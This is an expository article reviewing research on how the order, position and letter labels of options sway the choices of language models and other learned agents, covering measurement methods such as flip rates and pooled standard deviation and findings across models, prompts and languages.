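# Order, index and label effects in the choices of learned agents

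## What is an ordering artifact, and when is order a legitimate reason?

An ordering artifact occurs when a choice depends on the order of the options even though that order carries no information about which option is better. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book one of three flights to Lisbon. The list shows the morning flight first, then noon, then evening, and the agent books the morning one. When the traveller repeats the request, the flights, fares and times are the same but the evening flight is listed first, and the agent books that one instead.

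Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, ran a version of this test with hotels. In 3,600 tasks, 28 AI models chose among real New York hotels, and they nearly always saw each task again with the options swapped. Five models, all small and with downloadable weights, took whichever hotel came first in 88 to 100% of cases, almost regardless of price or rating. Kireyev set every model to give its most probable answer rather than a random draw, so luck doesn't explain the pattern. The choices of the other 23 depended at least partly on the hotels, but some were still affected by order. Most of Alibaba's Qwen3 models favoured the later hotel, picking the earlier one only about a fifth of the time.

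Similar dependence can arise in systems that never read a list of options, such as driving programs that receive data about the surrounding cars as one row of numbers, or trading programs that divide money among numbered assets.

### Language models and policies

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It produces an answer by adding one token at a time. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for instance by calling a booking service. The model reads its input as a sequence, so when it is given three flights, one of them has to be listed first. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and count the highest as its choice, instead of using a written answer.

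A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the policy by trial and error so that actions that earn more reward become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network with a fixed number of input slots. *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement for cars: each surrounding vehicle has a few slots for figures such as its position and speed, other slots describe the road and the agent's own car, and the network outputs a driving action.

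### Position, label and index

An item's position, label and index can each influence an agent's choice. An item is one of the things the agent chooses among or reads about. Its position is where the agent sees it, such as first in a list or top left on a page. Its label is the symbol attached to it, such as the letter A or a name. Its index is the slot it occupies in a network's input or output vector.

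An ordinary network has separate weights for each input slot, so it processes a car in slot 1 differently from the same car in slot 2. Duan and colleagues point out that a scene with M surrounding vehicles has M! possible input vectors (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), all describing the same traffic. Seven vehicles give 5,040 vectors, and nothing in an ordinary network guarantees the same action for all of them.

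Position and label are harder to pull apart, because in most lists they move together. Take two crude agents, one that always answers "A" and one that always takes the top line:

| List, from top to bottom | Always answers "A" | Always takes the top line |
|---|---|---|
| A morning, B noon, C evening | morning | morning |
| A evening, B morning, C noon | evening | evening |
| C morning, A noon, B evening | noon | morning |

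If A always comes first, shuffling the flights cannot separate a preference for the label A from a preference for the first position. Only the third list, where A is not first, can do that. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from scientific literature, had the same problem. Its system chose D on 22 of 50 questions, where an even spread would give 12 or 13. But D was also the last option, so the count could not show whether the system favored the letter or the last position.

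Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the letters from their positions in two ways. They shuffled the letters, so that B might come first, and they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its answer. On a general-knowledge test, the standard deviation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters barely changed it, to 5.1, while removing them cut it to 1.0, which suggests that the variation came from the labels more than the positions.

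Newer evidence from a newer model points the other way. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the questions of a Ukrainian legal exam and had models choose from the options alone. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time under Latin letters, 9.8% under Cyrillic letters and 9.0% under digits. If the model were responding to the letter A, these rates would have differed more. The labels did affect how often it picked the last option, which ranged from 31% to 48% depending on the symbols. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models which read both images and text remained sensitive to order after the letters were removed. A finding that a model "prefers A" is therefore ambiguous unless the experiment also puts the letter in other positions.

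### Invariance and equivariance

A permutation is a reordering of the same items. Three flights have six permutations, including the one that leaves them in place. Here x is the list of items, σ is a permutation, σx is the reordered list and f is the agent's rule. *Deep Sets* (2017), a paper on neural networks that take sets as inputs, defines two properties that f can have.

Permutation invariance means that the output stays the same when the inputs change places:

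f(σx) = f(x)

Permutation equivariance means that the outputs change places in the same way as the inputs and do not otherwise change:

f(σx) = σf(x)

A single answer about the whole collection, such as the total price of three flights or the steering angle of a car among seven others, should be invariant. Portfolio weights, the shares of money that go to each asset, should be equivariant, so that each asset keeps its share when the order changes. If a network receives gold, oil and wheat and returns 50%, 30% and 20%, it should return 20%, 50% and 30% when it receives wheat, gold and oil.

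The right property for a chosen item depends on how the agent names its choice. A flight's name should stay the same when the options are reordered (invariance), but a letter or slot number should change to follow the flight (equivariance). A model that always replies "A" looks stable if one counts letters, yet it picks a different item whenever a new one moves into first place. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) therefore counts a change when the content of the chosen option changes, whatever its letter, and calls the share of questions with such a change the flip rate. Portfolio weights should also follow their assets. A network that puts half the money into whatever asset occupies slot 1 fails this requirement, because it returns the same vector under every permutation.

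Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, set a weaker standard. Their ideal is that a model's average performance over a whole test stays about the same in any order. A model can meet that standard while changing many individual answers, as long as the new mistakes and new successes cancel out. This may be good enough for a benchmark score, but a traveller booking one flight could still get a different one if the options were reordered.

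### When order carries information

Sensitivity to order is not an error in itself. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, call observable information a "frame" if it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice. Whether the order of a list is a frame depends on how the list was made. Order is evidence if an item's position would change a careful chooser's estimate of its merit even after taking its description into account.

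Search results are an everyday example of position conveying quality, because a search engine puts popular or relevant results first (Rubinstein and Salant 2006, *A model of choice from lists*). This also makes the effect of position hard to measure on real sites, since the offers at the top are both the ones buyers look at more and the ones the site judged most relevant. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu 2018) avoided this problem with a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied the ranking. The average effect of one position was $1.92, less than earlier studies had estimated without an experiment. Rank affected which offers people examined, but not whether they bought an offer after examining it.

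An agent may therefore have a reason to favour the top of a real booking page but not the top of a shuffled list, though it may not know that the list was shuffled. One way to test whether a model is drawing an inference from rank is to tell it that the order is random. When Zheng and colleagues added a note saying so, the spread of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy across option letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1. If the model had been treating rank as a sign of quality, the spread would have fallen.

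Order also matters when instructions build on each other. "Drop the flights over €300, then take the fastest" yields a flight whenever one costs €300 or less. Reversing the steps can leave no flight, because the fastest one may cost more than €300.

When reports describe events over time, the order of events can be shown by the order of the reports or by the times stated in them. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) gives the example of a storm approaching a port: a tropical depression 96 hours out, a Category 2 storm at 48 hours, and a high probability of gales at 12 hours, when the port restricts shipping. Read forwards, the reports support the restriction. According to the paper, reading them backwards makes it look premature, so a system that ignored order would fail. The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because each report states its own time, and a reader who used those times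 would reach the same verdict in either direction. The order of events matters to the answer, but the order of reading matters only if the reports lack dates.

The order of an argument's premises should make no difference. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". In one type of inference, putting the premise about the specific case first raised the score of Code Llama 13B, a small model from Meta, from 0% to about 80%, but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score.

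In some cases, it is hard to say whether order is a legitimate reason. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built 1,000 questions out of random words and chose the "correct" options at random, so no option had any merit and a model should score about 25%. Some models scored above 95%. The researchers had moved the correct option to a chosen position in both the test question and the worked examples before it, and the models picked up the pattern. Following the pattern was sound induction because position predicted the right answer within that prompt, but the high scores are not evidence of what the models know.

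### Better, nearly equal, identical

Where order is uninformative, the harm depends on how far apart the items are.

Order effects are worst when they make an agent choose a worse item over a better one. A model that always books the first of two hotels will book the worse one whenever it is listed first. Showing this loss requires a measure of merit that doesn't come from the agent's own choices. Rubinstein and Salant proved that if a chooser picks the same item from a whole list as from splitting the list and comparing the winners of each part, the chooser behaves as if ranking the items by preference and using order only to break ties. A model that always takes the first item meets this condition, so its choices are the same as those of someone who finds all the items equally good and breaks ties by taking the first.

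*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests shopping agents on a page of products that are identical except that one has a slightly higher rating, which serves as an outside measure of merit. When the advantage was 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better product in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%. These results don't yet show that position caused the errors, since an agent can also overlook a small difference for other reasons.

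In the near-equal case, order decides between options that the model rates almost the same. Ok and colleagues found that answers flip mostly on questions where the model's two leading options have similar probabilities. Given one question that flips and one that doesn't, picking the one with the smaller gap between those probabilities typically identifies the flipping question about 85% of the time. But options that the model rates as nearly equal can still differ in merit. Two similar hotels at similar prices are close in merit, so the buyer loses very little either way. An exam question has one right answer however unsure the model may be, so a flip there can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

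When the items are identical, no choice is a mistake, but a rule that treats them symmetrically cannot pick one without an arbitrary tiebreaker such as a coin flip. A buyer who needs one product loses nothing by choosing this way. An investor dividing money between two assets can be worse off, because if the assets have the same expected return and the same risk but move independently, an uneven split adds risk without raising the expected return.

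So only overriding a better item makes every affected decision worse. The other two cases matter when they are repeated over many decisions. Allouah and colleagues estimated how often an agent would buy the same product at each position on a page of eight products, with everything else equal. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the product about 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and roughly five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. Their coefficients imply that the top row would take about 77% of sales, compared with half under an even split. No single buyer is worse off. Sales also even out across sellers if the page order varies at random between buyers, but if the platform keeps the order fixed, the seller in the corner loses most of its fair share of sales to products that are no better.

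## How is order dependence measured?

Researchers usually measure order dependence by asking a model the same question several times, changing only the order of the options, and recording which option it picks each time. Most choose the orders by rotation, moving the last option to the top and the others down a line until every option has appeared once in every position. A question with K options has K rotations.

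Ok and colleagues give an example from a set of school science questions, in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has to choose which type of energy a radiator gives off.

| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) |
| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A (electrical) |
| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A (solar) |
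| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A (light) |

The model answers A every time, so it chooses four different types of energy. A test that used only the first order would have marked its answer correct.

### Rotations or all orderings?

A set of orderings is balanced if every option appears equally often at every position. For K options, the rotations are the smallest balanced set, and all K! orderings are the largest one without repeats. With four options, rotations require 4 model calls per question and all orderings require 24; with ten options, they require 10 and 3,628,800. Tamba, in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, presents a tool that runs every ordering, which is practical only for short lists. *Maya a1* (2026) uses rotations when there are few options and random orderings when there are many.

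Rotations keep the options in the same circular order. In the table, light comes right after heat in every row except the last, where light is the first option and heat is the final one. With three or more options, no rotation reverses the list, so a model can look stable under rotation and still change its answer when the list is reversed.

Ok and colleagues measured how much order dependence is missed when only rotations of the options are tested, by running some models on all 24 orderings of four-option questions. On average, the models' answers changed on 37.7% of questions under the four rotations and on 47.2% under all 24 orderings. The undercount makes little difference when comparing models, because both counts ranked the combinations of model and benchmark almost identically. It matters more for individual questions, because about one in ten of those with stable answers under rotation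 had answers that changed under another balanced set of four orderings.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, found a similar gap with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They averaged the model's probabilities over the four rotations of each question's options, and separately over the four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages still favoured different options on 19% of questions. Every option appeared in every position in both averages, so the difference must come from the options' order relative to one another.

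Running all K! orderings closes that gap, but it doesn't separate the effect of letters from the effect of position if the top option is always labeled A. It also uses model calls that could have gone to more questions.

### How often the answer changes

The flip rate (FL) is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes at least once across the orderings, as it does in the radiator example. Computing it doesn't require an answer key.

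Flip rates from different studies are often not comparable. Some studies count the questions whose answer changes under any of the orderings tested. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) point out in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* that adding orderings can raise this count but not lower it, so a study with eight orderings will tend to report a higher rate than one with four. Other studies count how often two orderings produce different answers, which gives a lower rate. Khan and colleagues report that two orderings led Qwen3-0.6B to different choices 42% of the time, while its answers to 77% of questions changed at least once across eight orderings.

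Some flips are not caused by order, because many commercial models can answer an identical prompt differently on a second try, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Researchers can measure this by repeating one order and counting how often the answer changes. Ok and colleagues did this with three OpenAI models. Two calls to GPT-6-luna disagreed on 21.0% of questions when the order changed and on 16.8% when it didn't. For GPT-6.1-sol the figures were 1.6% and 1.7%, so its flip rate of 3.6% over four rotations is no evidence of an order effect.

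Other systems show a clearer difference between the effects of reordering and repetition. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the control on two of Google's Gemini models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, roughly half to three quarters of the flip rate remained after they subtracted the changes seen under repetition. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that assigns probabilities directly to a supplied list of options. Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of repeated comparisons, but swapping the two options changed its choice in almost 9% of cases.

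Without such a control, a balance of gains and losses doesn't show that flips are random, because real order effects can also cancel out across questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) concluded that the changes were random after finding that small models changed 25 to 30% of their answers to law-school admission questions after a shuffle, with about as many gains as losses.

### Where the answers land

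To see which positions a model favours, which the flip rate does not show, researchers measure letter selection rates, the share of all answers that fall on each letter. Zheng and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers at each letter. LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, 32.3% of the time.

The even split of correct answers was essential. If 40% of the correct answers on a test are C, a perfect model will choose C 40% of the time even though it has no bias. Balanced orderings avoid this problem on any test by putting the correct answer at each letter equally often.

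The pooled standard deviation, or pooled SD, condenses the letter selection rates into one number. If f(r) is the share of all answers, over all questions and orderings, that fall on position r, then

pooled SD = √[ (1/K) Σ (f(r) − 1/K)² ]

It is zero when the answers are spread evenly and grows as they pile up on some letters.

A small lean toward one position can be statistically significant if the sample is large. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's Claude answered 29,580 questions about escalation with five options in random order. It chose the first option 22.1% of the time and each of the others between 18.8% and 20.0% of the time. The standard deviation of these shares is only about 1.1 percentage points, but their chi-squared value, which measures how far the counts are from an even split, is about 96. The usual significance threshold for five positions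 is 9.49, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026). With a tenth of the data, the same lean would barely have crossed it.

### Why the pooled SD is a product of two factors

Ok and colleagues proved that under balanced orderings, the pooled SD equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The proof starts with the questions whose answers never change.

Suppose a model always picks "heat" as what a radiator gives off. Over the four rotations, "heat" appears once each at A, B, C and D, so the model picks each letter once. Every stable question spreads its answers evenly like this, whether the model is right or wrong, so only flipping questions can make the letter shares uneven.

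Let g(r) be the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on position r. Stable questions make up 1 − FL of the test and put 1/K of their answers on each position. Flipping questions make up the rest. Adding the two groups gives

f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves

f(r) − 1/K = FL × (g(r) − 1/K)

So at every position, the deviation from an even share is FL times the deviation among the flipping questions alone. Multiplying every deviation by the same number multiplies the standard deviation by that number too:

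pooled SD = FL × SD(g)

SD(g) is the positional skew. It measures how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions fall on the positions.

Two invented models show why the split is useful. Both answer four-option questions under all four rotations.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 60% | 20% |
| Flipping questions' answers on A, B, C, D | 35%, 21.7%, 21.7%, 21.7% | 55%, 15%, 15%, 15% |
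| Positional skew | 0.058 | 0.173 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% |
| Pooled SD | 0.035 | 0.035 |

For Model X, the flipping answers deviate from 25% by +10 points at A and about −3.3 points at each other letter, which gives a skew of 0.058. Multiplying by 0.6, the share of questions on which the order decides the answer, gives 0.035. For Model Y, the deviations are +30 and −10 points, the skew is 0.173, and the share is 0.2, so the product is again 0.035. The overall letter shares are also the same, so counting letters can't distinguish the models, although the order decides the answer three times as often for Model X, and Model Y leans much more strongly towards A when it does flip.

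Real models differ in this way too. Ok and colleagues found nearly the same pooled SD for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on questions about everyday physics and for the far smaller Llama-3.2-3B on logic questions, although the two models had opposite combinations of the two factors. A single model's lean can also change while its flip rate stays about the same. Jev's flip rates in two of the studies in *JEV versus LLMs* were 8.8% and 8.5%, but it favoured the second option in one study and had almost no preference in the other.

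The identity holds for any balanced set of orderings but fails for unbalanced ones, where an option that the model always picks might appear at A more often than at D. When Ok and colleagues drew four orderings at random, the product typically differed from the pooled SD by about a sixth. Subtracting the stable questions' uneven contribution corrects this error, and also requires no answer key.

The skew must also be computed only from the questions where the model's answer flips. Khan and colleagues report a "slot skew" as the second factor, but they compute it from all answers. This makes it another pooled score, which can rise because the model flips more often, leans more strongly toward one slot, or both.

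### How accuracy depends on where the correct answer stands

Another family of statistics uses the answer key. The recall of a letter is the share of questions with the correct answer at that letter that the model gets right. Zheng and colleagues introduced RStd, the standard deviation of these recalls, which *SATA-BENCH* (2025) writes as

RStd = √[ (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

where rᵢ is the recall of letter i and r̄ the average recall. Unlike raw letter counts, recalls don't rise merely because a letter is correct more often.

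If each question appears in only one order, recall for A and recall for D are measured on different questions, and one group may be harder. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found such a case when they had GPT-4.1 mini score each option without seeing the others, so that position could not matter. Its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was D was 77.4%, and rose to 82.6% when they left out questions with options such as "all of the above". Such options are nearly impossible to judge in isolation, and when one was correct, it was almost always option D.

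Rotations remove this problem because every question then contributes once to the recall of every letter. They also allow a similar factorization. Let SC be the share of questions that the model gets right under every rotation, and hⱼ its accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct answer is at letter j. The accuracy at letter j is then

Aⱼ = SC + FL × hⱼ

SC is the same at every letter, so RStd equals FL × SD(h). This explains how RStd could fall from 5.56 to 0.81 percentage points while the flip rate hardly moved, from 54.7% to 53.3%, when Hanna and Feng told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering. The model's accuracy had become nearly equal across the letters, but its answers still changed with the order on more than half of the questions.

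A simpler statistic is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions for the correct answer, max Aⱼ − min Aⱼ. Zheng and colleagues measured it by moving every correct answer to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% with all correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D, a gap of 27 points. Li and colleagues use the same statistic and control only the position of the correct answer, so it does not isolate the effect of reordering the wrong options. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) instead divides the worst accuracy by the best, which makes models of different ability easier to compare. For LLaMA-30B that ratio would be 0.60.

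Statistics based on accuracy can entirely miss changes in a model's choices. Suppose a model alternates between heat and light over the four rotations of the radiator question. Because heat is correct, the model is right when heat is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D. If solar were the correct answer, the same four choices would all be wrong, and the gap would be zero.

Average accuracy misses even more order dependence, because it shows only the net change in correct answers. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the order of the options in 1,700 questions for GPT-6.1-sol. The number of correct answers rose by only six, but 170 answers changed: 62 from wrong to right, 56 from right to wrong, and 52 from one wrong option to another.

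### How accuracy limits the flip rate

A highly accurate model has little room to flip. When a question flips, the model has given at least two different answers to it, and only one option is correct, so at least one of those answers is wrong. A test with N questions and K rotations produces NK answers. If A is the accuracy over all of them, NK(1 − A) are wrong, and the number of flipping questions can't be larger than that. Dividing by N gives the cap that Ok and colleagues derive:

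FL ≤ min(1, K(1 − A))

At 95% accuracy with four options, the flip rate can be at most 20%. On 100 questions, each asked under four rotations, the model gives 400 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the flip rate reaches 20% only if those errors fall on 20 different questions. A question that the model answers with A under every rotation produces three wrong answers, so at most six of the 100 questions could follow that pattern.

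The cap on the flip rate rises with the number of options. With ten options, a model that is 95% accurate could still flip on half of the questions. With four options, a model that is at most 75% accurate could flip on every question. A low flip rate on an easy test may therefore be due more to the test being easy than to the model resisting reordering.

The flip rate (FL) limits how much order can change accuracy. Stable questions are answered correctly under every rotation or incorrectly under every rotation, so the accuracies under any two rotations can differ by at most FL.

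### What the two factors track

Ok and colleagues computed both factors for 41 checkpoints (released versions of models) with downloadable weights, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy (−1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed). The rank correlation between positional skew and accuracy was only −0.33.

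Since accuracy caps the flip rate, some of that correlation could be a product of arithmetic. But the correlation was −0.88 among the four-option results with accuracy of at most 75%, where the cap has no effect. It was also −0.94 when the researchers measured accuracy on one group of questions and flips on another. Paruchuri and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 across 18 models that read images and text, though they used the same trials to estimate ability and measure flips.

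The link between flips and a small gap between the two leading options holds even among questions that a model got wrong under every rotation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. In pairs of these questions where only one flipped, that question typically had the smaller gap 76% of the time.

The skew follows the letter prior, a model's preference for each letter regardless of the option it labels. The researchers estimated the prior on 5% of the questions and measured the skew on the rest. To estimate it, they averaged each letter's probability over the rotations, which largely cancels out the effect of the options' contents. Models with a more uneven prior had a larger skew, even after accounting for accuracy, and their flipping answers leaned towards the letters that the prior favoured. On four-option questions, the similarity between the direction of this lean and that of the prior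 was typically 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers scrambled the prior's letters, the similarity fell to −0.10. Dividing out the estimated prior also reduced the skew, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout, so the "letter" preference could equally be a preference for a position.

None of this explains why a model flips. The identity is arithmetic and would hold for any pattern of answers, including random ones. Close competition between two options is a plausible cause, but Ok and colleagues only observed that it correlates with flipping. They didn't test whether changing a model's internal uncertainty changes its flip rate.

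A stable answer can also be wrong. A model that chooses "light" under every rotation of the radiator question has a flip rate of zero on that question but is wrong all four times. Song and colleagues found that even when Jev chose the same option in all eight orders they tried, that option was often wrong.

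## How much does option order still change language models' answers to test questions?

In English, moving the correct answer from one letter to another now changes the scores of large DeepSeek and OpenAI models by 4 or 5 percentage points on average. The effect can be several times larger in other languages. A model whose score stays steady may still change many of its answers when the options move.

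### What the 2023 studies found

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. For each question, they used the answer key to find the orders that helped and hurt the model most. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 97.3% with the most helpful orders and 84.2% with the most harmful ones, a gap of 13.1 points. GPT-4's largest gap was 53.0 points, on abstract algebra, and InstructGPT's was 74.1 points, on the logic puzzles. The range of approximately 13% to 75% in the paper's abstract covers both models and is in percentage points.

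The gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others, so a single shuffle of a test would not move a score by that much. A model that guessed at random in each of the 24 orders of four options would have a gap close to 100 points.

Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy after moving every correct answer to the same letter. Besides the 27-point gap for LLaMA-30B, they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.2% with all correct answers at C and 60.9% with all of them at D. One version of Falcon-40B, an open model of the time, scored 38.3% with them at A and 69.1% with them at D. Such changes could reverse a ranking. In the original order, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat LLaMA-30B 67.2% to 53.1%, but with all correct answers at A, it lost 65.3% to 68.2%.

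Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason step by step did little to even out its accuracy across the answer letters. The standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 4.5 points on one test and rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on another.

### The same test on newer models

Li and colleagues moved the correct answers in the same way for eight newer models. They ran each model four times on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, once with every correct answer at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. The prompts had either no worked examples or five, and the model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst letter for the correct answer.

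| Model | Mean | Direct, no examples | Step by step, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.7 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.2 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.6 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
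| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

The smallest model is much more biased than all the others, but the rest of the table gives little support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less biased. Qwen3-32B has the lowest mean gap, lower than Qwen3-235B or the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. When the models answer directly without examples, Qwen3-235B has a gap of 12.1 points and Qwen3-8B only 6.6. In the same setting, DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of DeepSeek-V3.2, though it is more than twice the size.

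This may be partly because total size is a poor measure for some of these models. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of them. But both DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, so this cannot explain the difference between them.

Progress since 2023 also looks smaller when the prompts match. When Zheng and colleagues had models answer directly without examples, Llama-2-70B had a gap of 7.1 points, and five of the eight newer models have a larger gap in the same setting. This comparison is rough, because Zheng and colleagues read the open models' letter probabilities, while Li and colleagues read the written answers. Reasoning brings a clearer improvement. When models are simply asked to think step by step, none has a gap above 5.1 points in English.

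The most extreme figure depended on the worked examples in the prompt as well as on the model. Qwen3-1.7B's score dropped by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, but only if the prompt contained five examples with direct answers. Without them, its gap was 15.3 points. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can add bias when their correct answers are spread unevenly over the letters, and five answers can't be spread evenly over four letters. They call the examples' influence on the largest models marginal, but GPT-5.2's biggest gap in English, 8.1 points, came with five examples of step-by-step reasoning.

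### A steady score with unsteady answers

Hanna and Feng rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions and found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, changed its answer on 22.5% of them. Its accuracy, however, was almost the same whichever letter marked the correct answer. The standard deviation across the four letters was 0.42 points, so the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was at most 1.2 points. The model would therefore look nearly unbiased on the measure used by Li and colleagues.

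The flip rate was 20.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, 31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. On easier questions from school science tests, the rates fell to 6.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 14.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes may be random.

People who run a model on their own computer often compress it by storing its weights in fewer bits, which can make a small model change its answers more often when the options are reordered. Khan and colleagues simulated this compression for two small Qwen3 models. Going from 16 bits to 6 did not increase the changes, but at 4 bits Qwen3-0.6B made different choices under two orderings 64% of the time, up from 42%, and Qwen3-1.7B did so 34% of the time, up from 28%. Accuracy also fell, by 14.3 and 5.6 points respectively, and the extra changes were no more than Khan and colleagues would expect from random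 errors at that lower accuracy.

### Other languages

Li and colleagues also ran the test in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with 1,425 questions per language, and asked the models to think step by step. Moving the correct answers from one placement to another changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The Chinese gap was slightly larger than Qwen3-1.7B's 19.5, and it means that GPT-5.2 answered at least a fifth of the questions correctly under one placement and incorrectly under the other.

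No single language produced a large gap in every model. Qwen3-32B had the largest gap, 29.5 points in Arabic, but its gap in Chinese was only 2.6. Qwen3-30B's worst language was Japanese, at 27.5 points. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Size helps somewhat more in the four languages other than English than it does in English, since Qwen3-235B averaged 4.6 points over those four and Qwen3-32B averaged 9.8. But GPT-5.2 averaged 9.2, the same as Qwen3-8B.

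A developer who has tested a model only in English therefore knows little about how option order will affect its answers in another language. Li and colleagues do not explain why one model has trouble with Arabic and another with Chinese.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Some models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues conclude that such models are almost immune to position bias, but their support for this on multiple-choice questions is an improvement in one model. They tried the mode on only two models, both from DeepSeek. It made DeepSeek-V3.2's scores more even across the letters. DeepSeek-V4's scores were already nearly even without it, which left little room for improvement, and its accuracy dropped when the mode was on.

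*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tested six large reasoning models, each on 1,037 law-school admission questions, before and after shuffling the answer options once. GPT-5 went from right to wrong or wrong to right on 5 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7 and Claude Opus 4 on 11. QwQ-32B, a weaker model, did so on 64. These numbers are small, and at least for GPT-5 they are not evidence of an order effect, because its answers differed on 7.2% of the questions when it answered each one five times in the same order. The shuffle changed whether it was right on only 0.5%.

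The small reasoning models in the same test were far less stable, changing 25 to 30% of their answers after the shuffle. Much of this may be due to chance. Even when the options stayed in place, one of these models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions.

Hanna and Feng also found mixed results when they told ordinary models to reason before answering. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell from 20.3% to 13.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 2.5 points and Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed.

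Another experiment suggests that long reasoning can even strengthen a model's bias toward options in certain positions. According to the news site NeuronFeed, researchers tested 13 combinations of model and prompt and found that position bias increased with reasoning length in 12 of them, even after controlling for accuracy. The full DeepSeek-R1 had a bias score of 0.019 overall, but 0.071 on the quarter of answers with the longest reasoning.

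Hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the correlation between reasoning length and position bias could be misleading on its own. The researchers therefore cut off chains of reasoning at different points and had the model continue from there. A 7-billion-parameter model switched to the option in its preferred position 16% of the time when it continued from an early point and 32% of the time when it continued from a late one. This is better evidence that something in the reasoning itself adds to the bias, at least in small models.

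The effect of position also depends on the kind of question. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models acting as judges were much less affected by position on factual questions than on questions about which answer people prefer.

### Why high scores hide order effects

The best results for reasoning models come from tests on which they make almost no mistakes. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences between conditions to show, which is known as a ceiling effect.

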